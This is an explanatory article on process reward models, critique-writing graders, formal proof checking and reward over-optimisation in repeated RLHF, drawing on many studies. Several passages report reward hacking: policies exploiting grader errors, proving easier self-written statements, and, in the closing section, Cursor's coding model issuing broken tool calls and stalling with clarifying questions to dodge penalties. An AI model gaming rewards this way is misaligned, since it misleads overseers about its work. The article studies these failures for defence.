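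A step's soft label is the share of continuations from it that end correctly, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still gives these as the two common definitions. If seven of eight continuations from the step "100 rises to 120" reach the correct answer, 96, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. If only one of eight continuations from "a 20% fall takes it back to 100" corrects the mistake and reaches 96, the soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, so the false step passes.

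More continuations can make hard labels worse. If each one has a 10% chance of recovering from a false step, the chance that at least one recovers is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with their own marks on 160 steps. The labels matched 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. The 86% figure comes from grade-school problems, with continuations written by a 70-billion-weight model. For the training data they used eight continuations from a 7-billion-weight model, so those labels may have been less accurate.

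Soft labels don't solve the problem either. If the question is only whether the price ends higher, lower or unchanged, nearly every continuation of "the cut came last, and the last change decides" will end in "lower", so the false step gets a label close to 1 by either definition. Because this method still labels a step by the final answer, it can reward the same bad reasoning that outcome supervision rewards.

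The labels nevertheless produced a useful reward. Reinforcement learning with a reward after each step raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using a reward model trained on final answers raised the same model's scores to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards accounted for about two points of each gain. These scores measure only whether the final answer is correct. The only human input to this training was the problems and their known answers.

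Automatic labelling also made large datasets easier to build. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a search procedure that produced 1.5 million step labels from about 12,000 questions.

### What automatic labels miss

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had first tried to build a process reward model from continuations. For the comparison, they trained the same 7-billion-weight model on each kind of label and tested the resulting reward models in two ways. On ProcessBench, a reward model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, and the score balances both abilities. In the other test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the score is how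 often the chosen solution's final answer is right.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Picking a right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (the Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgements | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

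Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with less than a third as much data as the Qwen team's own sets. The team's continuation labels were narrowly the best on final answers, but majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than every row in the table.

The two tests disagree because the second one gives credit for tolerance. A solution with a right answer and a bad step counts as a success when a reward model picks it and as a missed opportunity when a strict one rejects it. This probably also explains why Wang and colleagues had found their automatic labels better than PRM800K, since they compared the two by final answers. (They offered other reasons as well: their dataset was four times larger, and its solutions resembled those of the models they were testing.)

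The Qwen team then looked only at solutions like the third price answer, where the conclusion is right but a step is wrong. The reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data caught 3.8% of these, and the one trained on PRM800K caught 38.2%. Human labels helped a great deal, but the model trained on them still missed most of these solutions, possibly because PRM800K contains so few of them.

The team got better results by combining two automatic sources. They kept a solution for training only if its continuations and a language model's judgment placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on a larger set filtered the same way scored 73.5 at finding first errors and caught 53.9% of the wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. But o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that the team only prompted to check solutions,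 scored 87.9 on the same first-error test.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why scores learned from continuations should not be multiplied. Such a score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, so it already takes the earlier steps into account. If three successive steps each leave a 90% chance of success, the solution's chance is still 90%, but multiplying the scores would give 73%. For these reward models, using the score after the last step worked better. It is hard to call that process supervision, because the last score mostly reflects whether the answer looks right.

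### The position in 2026

Process reward models remain in use, but recent work treats them as risky to use as the main source of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit systematic errors in them, gaining reward without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that because a process reward model predicts whether a step is right, it brings back the opportunities for gaming that automatic checks of final answers had removed. It proposes having a program check each step instead, which works only for steps with a formally specified input and output.

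According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on process reward models is still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. The paper extends the approach to models that look up documents while they reason. Their steps can be logically valid but unsupported by the retrieved passage, so the grader has to check both the logic and the support.

These limits matter most for problems without a final answer to check against. Proofs are the clearest case, because the conclusion is part of the question and only the reasoning can be right or wrong. A grader can read the whole proof and give it one score for soundness instead of scoring each step. This is still process supervision, but the reward no longer shows which step was wrong.

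### Training on graded proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model attempted them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

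The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, writes down the problems it finds and gives a score. (Graders that write critiques before scoring are the subject of the next section.) The verifier's own reward was

1 − |its score − the expert's score|,

so it earned 1 for matching the expert, 0.5 for missing by half a point and 0 for calling a worthless proof perfect.

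This reward didn't depend on whether the verifier's objections were true. Suppose the verifier reads "Lower, because the cut came last", which deserves 0 as a proof. If it gives a score of 0 but falsely objects that the price is unchanged, it still earns full reward, because the expert's score contains nothing that could correct the objection.

The researchers therefore also asked the experts to score the verifier's criticisms on whether the problems it named were real and justified its verdict. They trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on these scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The false objection to the price proof would now receive a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. Most of the critique methods in the previous section don't test whether an objection is sound.

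After this change, the average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier produced those ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from it. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

The policy that writes the proofs has to assess its own work too. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to prove something and then check the proof tended to declare it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They set the reward, for responses in the required format, to

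0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-criticism).

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the policy rates it as perfect and 0.24 if the policy accurately describes its flaws. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate self-assessment brings the reward to 0.62, while claiming a full score brings it to at most 0.50. The policy therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers, and it still gains by reporting any it can't fix.

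### Continuing with fewer human labels

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. The researchers first helped the experts by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing them the problems it reported. They then noticed that both people and models find it easier to check a reported problem than to find one, and automated the whole procedure.

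For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier examines the report several times and decides by majority whether the flaw is real. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no flaws, the proof gets a 1. The remaining cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

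Repeated checking works against careless misses. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 analyses will find it at least once 99.9% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of error the verifier never recognises. A proof with such an error would be labelled 1, and the next verifier would train on that label and learn to accept more proofs like it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more room there is for errors that graders share and for policies that exploit them.

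Mathematical experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's final competition proofs, which provided an outside check on the results. Using a great deal of computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem it began with 64 attempts and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed 64 checks in a row. The proofs that experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 checks, which suggests that the verifier was reliable on problems of this kind. This is weaker evidence of its reliability in research mathematics, where nobody has a marking scheme.

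### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to trust a grader's judgement of the reasoning. The statement and the proof are both written in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. A trainer can give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, so persuasive writing doesn't affect the reward. Systems that write formal proofs have done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in 2024, though it needed a lot of computation, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025.

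People and models still do most mathematical reasoning in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) connects this reasoning to formal checking by using Lean to label the steps of proofs, then training a verifier on those labels that reads only natural language. The labels cost less than experts' labels and are more reliable than another model's judgments. But the verifier is itself a learned model and can be wrong, unlike Lean's check of a formal proof.

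Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Suppose someone translates the price question and mistakenly takes the cut as 20% of the original price p. The formal claim is then

p + 0.2p − 0.2p = p,

and Lean will accept a proof of it because it is true. Anyone who learned only that the proof had passed would conclude that the price is unchanged. The intended claim takes 20% of the raised price:

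1.2p − 0.2 × 1.2p = 0.96p.

Lean has no access to the question in English, so it can't detect when the formal statement differs from it. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a statement assumes that a price is both above and below 100, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

During training, a policy that writes its own formal statements can earn a reward by proving something easier than the problem it was given, which is a form of reward hacking. People can prevent this by writing the statements in advance, but their work then grows with the number of problems.

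People still have a lot of work to do even when much of the checking is automatic. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem the manuscript claims. If it doesn't, somebody has to check the argument itself. Even at one working day per manuscript, the whole set would take one mathematician about three years.

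## How can a few human critiques supervise many model outputs?

Reinforcement learning produces far more text than OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, so developers train a grader on a limited number of human critiques and use it to judge everything else. In one project described below, human critiques of 12,000 pairs of responses helped supervise about 480,000 critiques written by a model.

These graders are generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the verdict may be a score for one response or a choice between two. Most of the work below uses pairs of responses.

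To train such a grader, developers show a language model a question and two responses, A and B, that a person has compared. The model writes several critiques, each ending in a choice of A or B. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its choice matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm such as GRPO then makes the model more likely to produce the whole text of the rewarded critiques, even though the reward depends only on the final choice.

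A model that reasons badly about a mathematics problem will rarely get the right answer, but a grader choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing. If the grader finds the real difference between the responses in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be luck. Training will reinforce the critiques behind those lucky verdicts as much as the sound ones.

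### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF, also the name of their method). They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses and wrote down their reasons, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each grader's critique with the human one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26.1% of its correct verdicts. The figure was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained as a grader. The paper's headline range of 20–30% is too low for the last two models. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

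In one example, a grader compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human critic had also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

"Flawed" here means that a critique differs too much from the human one, so a critique that finds a real fault the person didn't mention can also count as flawed. The researchers tested their method on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared each critique's main points with those of the human critique, but with only 36 when it didn't have the human text. GPT-5 mini agreed with 42 labels with the human text and 24 without it. Having a human critique to compare against thus makes judging much easier for a model. But with only 49 cases, Gemini's true accuracy with the human text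 could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%, so the percentages above are rough.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split each human critique into separate reasons, and another model to count how many of them appeared among a grader's top five. They call the share of human reasons that matched "rationale consistency". The best of 19 models reached only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

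In one of their examples, the task is to write adverts with a limit of 100 characters. Both models correctly chose response B. o3 found that response A broke the limit, while o3-mini credited B for a heading that said its adverts were under 100 characters. A grader like o3-mini would reward a policy for claiming to follow an instruction.

Training on verdicts alone made the grader's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of stated reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers call this "deceptive alignment", but their experiments test whether the grader's reasons match people's, not whether it intends to deceive.

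### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

In RM-NLHF, a grader gets 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique are similar enough to a human critic's. The similarity score, F1, must be above 0.5. It combines precision (the share of the grader's points that the person also made) with recall (the share of the person's points that the grader also made). If the person made two points and the grader makes four, including one of those two, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33, so the grader gets no bonus.

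The researchers first tried recall alone, and the grader learned to write many criticisms to cover the right ones. With F1, it learned to repeat the same criticism after long training. They then instructed the model that measured similarity to check for repetition.

Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs. In an early test, giving the bonus on some pairs and not others worked worse than giving no bonus. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two responses and the grader's critique, with no human critique as input. MetaRM could then supply the bonus for the other pairs, about 128,000 in total. They kept retraining it on the human-critiqued pairs as the grader's writing changed, because a fixed MetaRM became less accurate over time.

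The improvement in the grader was modest. Across seven benchmarks, which test whether a grader picks the better response, the 7-billion-weight version averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but this doesn't match the seven scores it lists.)

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* proposes a stricter reward that multiplies the verdict's score by a score for matching the person's reasons. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, but would earn 1 in RM-NLHF. The stricter reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25.1% to 37.2%. The larger of two models averaged 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when trained on verdicts alone. But the method needs a human critique for every training pair.

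Other researchers have replaced human critiques with ones written by language models. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave reward models such critiques, which made the reward models more accurate and reduced the human labelling they needed. In Critic-RM, which Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, the model writes several critiques of each response itself, each with a score from 1 to 10. The developers keep a pair of responses only if the response favoured by the preference label has the higher average score. The model then merges or ranks the remaining critiques and is trained further to write a critique and give a score.

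Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and language models acting as judges. But their filter compares scores with preference labels, so a critique that gives a good response a high score for a bad reason can pass. The ranking step might catch it, but the model is judging its own critiques in that step.

### Turning critiques into rubrics

MetaRM reduces a critique to one number, which doesn't show the grader what it missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human critiques to produce a short rubric for each pair, listing the key points a good critique should cover. If response A to the price question is "unchanged", one key point might be "Response A treats both percentages as shares of the same price".

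Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote these rubrics by converting human critiques from HelpSteer3. The researchers then trained a rubric generator to produce similar rubrics from the question and the two responses alone, so that it could also write them for pairs without a human critique. They trained a verifier to compare the grader's critique with the rubric and label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. Qwen3.7-Max also provided the labels for that training.

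If m key points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

This is again an F1 score, with precision m/(m + e) and recall m/(m + u + e). With three points matched (m), one missing (u) and one incorrect (e), the score is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the grader had left out the point it got wrong, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75, so the grader has a reason to leave out a point when it isn't sure. The score ignores anything outside the rubric, so a critique can add a false objection without losing points, unless the objection contradicts a key point.

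As in RM-NLHF, this score counts only when the verdict is right. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the critique above earns 1.67 with a right verdict and 0 with a wrong one. Without this rule, a grader could earn reward by listing the expected points and then choosing either response. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar problem, in which a grader rewarded only for its reasons began giving verdicts that contradicted them. In RM-NLHF, giving the bonus to critiques with wrong verdicts lowered average accuracy from 63.4% to 62.8%. The rule also discards few good critiques, since those with wrong verdicts were almost always flawed. But it assumes the person chose correctly. If the person preferred "unchanged", a critique that correctly argues for 96 earns 0.

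When all eight critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict, EnGRICH adds a refinement to the group, much as Critique-GRPO does. The grader revises one critique using the rubric and the verifier's labels, without being told the right choice, and the revision replaces the original if its verdict is right. But with only two choices, switching the wrong verdict always makes it right, even if the revision's reasons are no better. The revision will earn a smaller bonus if its reasons cover few key points.

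Li and colleagues trained graders on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. They compared EnGRICH with six baselines, including the untrained model, imitation of the human critiques, and GRPO on verdicts alone. On seven benchmarks, the Qwen3-4B grader averaged 69.2% with EnGRICH, 66.3% with RM-NLHF and 65.9% with verdicts alone. Imitating human critiques lowered its average from 62.9% before training to 61.4%. With Gemma 3 12B, EnGRICH scored 70.3%, RM-NLHF 67.2% and verdicts alone 67.4%. RM-NLHF therefore did about the same as training on verdicts alone in this comparison, though Li and colleagues used different models and less data than the original RM-NLHF study.

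EnGRICH also improved the critiques. GPT-5.5 judged that 17% of the Gemma grader's correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, and that this rose to 26% when the key-point score was removed from the grader's reward.

The human critiques alone were not enough. When the researchers used key points only on the 12,000 human-critiqued pairs, the Gemma grader averaged 67.4%, no better than with verdicts alone. When they used key points everywhere but stopped training the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques, the average was 66.7%. The gain depended on training the generator further. On the 48,000 other pairs, that training rewarded the generator when its rubric scored critiques with right verdicts above critiques with wrong ones, so preference labels shaped most of the rubrics' later development. The human critiques still contributed, since results improved steadily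 as the researchers increased the number of critiques from none to 12,000.

### Does a better grader train a better policy?

These benchmarks measure how often a grader chooses the right response, but developers want the grader to improve a policy. All three 2026 studies tested for that improvement. Critic-RM's main results concern the grader's accuracy and whether its critiques help correct faulty reasoning.

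Li and colleagues trained copies of one small Qwen policy for 100 steps, each with a different Gemma grader.

| Training of the grader | Grader's average accuracy | Policy: following instructions | Policy: general chat | Policy: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts alone | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency | 66.6 | 83.5 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
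| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The most accurate grader produced the best policy on every test, and the least accurate produced the worst of the four trained policies. In between, verdicts alone and RM-NLHF changed places depending on the test. This supports a link between accuracy and policy quality, but with only four graders it is weak support. (The rationale-consistency grader was also at a disadvantage, because it could train only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.)

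The instruction-following test, IFEval, is the most informative of the three because a program checks the answers, for example by counting words. Language models judge the other two tests, so a policy could do well on them by learning preferences that the grader and the judge share. After training with EnGRICH, the policy followed all the instructions in 12 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than before. Training with the other three graders made it slightly worse on this test.

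In the RM-NLHF study, Wang and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek policy with either their grader or a verdict-only grader, also for 100 steps. Averaged over four judge models, the RM-NLHF policy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Its lead was 23 percentage points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge but only 5 when Qwen3-Max-Thinking was.

The rationale-consistency grader raised a policy's score on creative writing to 69.1%, compared with 62.0% with a verdict-only grader. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative writing benefited more because its prompts often contain requirements, such as a strict word limit, that a careless grader doesn't check.

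Each team tested its own method, and in none of these tests did people judge the resulting policies. Training for 100 steps also gives little evidence of whether a grader stays reliable when a policy has more time to find the grader's weaknesses. The next section covers this problem.

### When one person's critique is the answer key

A rater can choose the better response but give a bad reason. Suppose response A to the price question is "unchanged" and response B is "lower, because the cut came last". The rater prefers B and writes that A is wrong, that B reaches the right conclusion, and that B explains it correctly. A model turns these remarks into three key points.

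A grader that accepts B's explanation matches all three points and scores 1. A better grader also chooses B, but objects that the order of the changes makes no difference. The verifier is told to judge only how a critique addresses the key points it receives, so it should mark the third point as incorrect. The better grader then scores 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Training would favour the grader that repeats the rater's mistake, and that grader would then approve similar reasoning from the policy.

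In RM-NLHF, a sound objection that the rater did not think of also lowers precision and can prevent the grader from getting its bonus. In EnGRICH, such an objection gets no reward unless the rubric generator happens to include it. Both methods therefore train the grader to notice what raters usually notice, which may not include the subtle errors that developers most need it to find.

Annotators often disagree, so a grader has no single human judgement to match. For the creative-writing test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three people annotated each of 350 examples. The researchers removed the 41% on which the annotators disagreed, which made the test cleaner but left 207 examples. A grader trained on one critique per pair would treat one annotator's view of a disputed example as correct and penalise the others. Wang and colleagues similarly warn in RM-NLHF that critiques from HelpSteer3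 may not suit regions or cultures with different preferences.

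## What happens when the loop is repeated?

As training changes a policy, its grader can become less reliable, so developers repeat the loop with new judgements and an updated grader. How well this works depends on how much the policy changes between updates and on what the people giving feedback can see.

### How quality can fall while the score rises

Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The policy writes 16 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

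The scores vary more than quality does, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above average. Its true quality is only about 1.25 above average, because the other half of the gain is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

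gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Choosing from more answers makes the shortfall larger but doesn't make quality fall, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a score about 4.6 above average and quality about 2.3 above average.

Quality falls only if the error behaves differently, usually because some trait, such as length, keeps raising the score after it starts to lower quality. Suppose that an answer of L sentences has a quality of L − L²/10, and that raters compared only answers of one to four sentences. Among these, the longer answer was always better, so the grader learned to add a point for every sentence. Training on this grader's scores improves the answers up to five sentences, where quality peaks at 2.5. At ten sentences quality is back to 0, and at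 twelve it is −2.4, while the score has risen to 12. This fall in quality as the score rises is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments, but they think failures on unfamiliar responses explain most of the decline they measured.

To measure it, they needed to know the true quality of every response, which would have taken too many human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and then served as graders. When the developer picks the best of n answers, true quality follows the curve

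quality = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the grader. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, b × log d replaces b × d, so the decline is more gradual. The researchers chose the first curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

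Larger graders and more comparisons both improved true quality, but a grader trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than guessing. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the policy was no better than one that had moved the same distance from its starting point without a penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality.

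More data postpones the decline, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the policy may move a KL divergence of K. Leaving out constants, the limit is

√min(log M, K).

Once K is larger than log M, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only 41%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, though they again used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people. The proof assumes that pairs are chosen for comparison without any information about quality, and in the experiments every response came from the starting model. But in a repeated loop, earlier judgements shape the policy that writes the next responses,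 so new comparisons can cover the responses that the last grader got wrong.

### New judgements in every round

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated both its reward models and its policies about once a week with new human feedback.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of repeating the loop. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new grader in each, its final quality should be b × d × log k higher than after a single round. Four rounds would add 1.39 × b × d, and doubling the number to eight would add another 0.69 × b × d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. New rounds also don't recover the half of the score that was independent error in the first example.

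Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of repeated training. The policy had 410 million weights, the graders had 70 or 160 million, and a reward model with 7 billion weights stood in for human raters. After one round, true quality collapsed when the policy moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, it held up much better at the same distance. Some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried, and most methods improved little after the third round.

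The best approach was to train each new grader on the comparisons from all rounds and to restart the policy from its original version each time. A policy that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, because its responses had become so uniform that further training had few alternatives to reinforce. Restarting avoids this but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. These models are very small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how many rounds a large model needs.

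Collecting new human judgements in each round is also expensive. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe for open-source developers, who usually can't afford it. A preference model trained on existing datasets supplies the judgements in every round. The policy's responses are new each time, but no person is there to notice if the preference model keeps making the same error.

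### Stopping to ask an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to use as little of an expert's time as possible. They trained a policy on a grader's scores until expert-judged quality dropped, then collected critiques of the policy's latest responses, used them to update the grader, and resumed training.

A stronger model played the human expert throughout. In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each sampled response and scored the response out of 100. The grader started as another copy of the model being trained.

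The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They called this gain the performance gap, then measured how much of it other methods could recover with fewer expert judgements.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
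|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Prompting, with rubrics based on critiques | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the expert samples | About 35%, with 1/30 |
| Fine-tuning, smaller datasets | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| Fine-tuning, largest dataset | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

In the prompting method, the expert model read ten graded responses and wrote a rubric, which the researchers added to the grader's prompt. They generated several rubrics and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. After every 50 training steps, the expert judged about 100 new responses. If the expert's average score had dropped by at least one standard deviation, the researchers stopped and wrote new rubrics.

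Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking for a drop, and hardly any went into the critiques that the rubrics used. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than a grader that had learned nothing from the expert, although the researchers had also used the expert to find that grader's best stopping point. Putting complete expert critiques in the prompt as examples mostly worked less well than using rubrics.

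Fine-tuning changed the grader's weights to make it reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Fine-tuning needed thousands of critiques at the start, because training on only a few made the grader agree less with the expert. The fine-tuned graders were more robust, and the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps without waiting for quality to drop. The stop-and-check procedure was therefore used only in the prompting runs, which recovered much less of the gap.

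With a grader trained only on the expert's scores, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round, even though that grader had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run for stories. The grader trained on full critiques supported 800 steps between updates. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the expert's words, because the score-only grader also gave its verdict without first writing any reasoning. But another test suggests that the critiques carried most of the information. Graders trained on the critiques without the scores closed about 80% of the gap, as much as graders trained on both.

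Ye and Benton checked for a drop so often because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. After 350 steps of training on stories, rubrics based on new critiques generally agreed with the expert less than the first rubrics had at the start. In another test, the researchers went back to the original story policy and trained it with fine-tuned graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the original policy's stories, did not. So the later critiques had helped the graders judge the responses that training produces.

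The reduction in expert samples may not carry over to human experts. The expert model both supervised the training and judged the results, so a story that exploited its preferences would count as an improvement. When the researchers trained directly on its scores, the responses eventually collapsed into a narrow pattern, and they had to stop that training early to set their 100% mark. They also ran each method only once or twice. Even the story run that used the fewest expert samples needed about 3,000. If each sample took 27 minutes, as an annotated example did in the ILF code project, one person would need about 1,350 hours.

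### Learning from users every few hours

A company with a popular product can get feedback without hiring experts. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding model on the behaviour of real users. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs a set of tests to catch any decline and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. (The textual hints used for the later Composer 2.5 are a separate method.)

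This speed keeps the feedback on-policy, or close to it. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. They also prefer real users to simulated ones because a coding environment is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the new training, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. It also doesn't define a dissatisfied follow-up, which could mean anything from "that's wrong" to a repeated request.

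Cursor found two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands a coding model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scored 1 and a failure −1. An attempt with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, while a broken call would score 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which made an honest attempt the better choice.

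In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since code it hadn't written couldn't be penalised. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Without intervention, the share of responses that included edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

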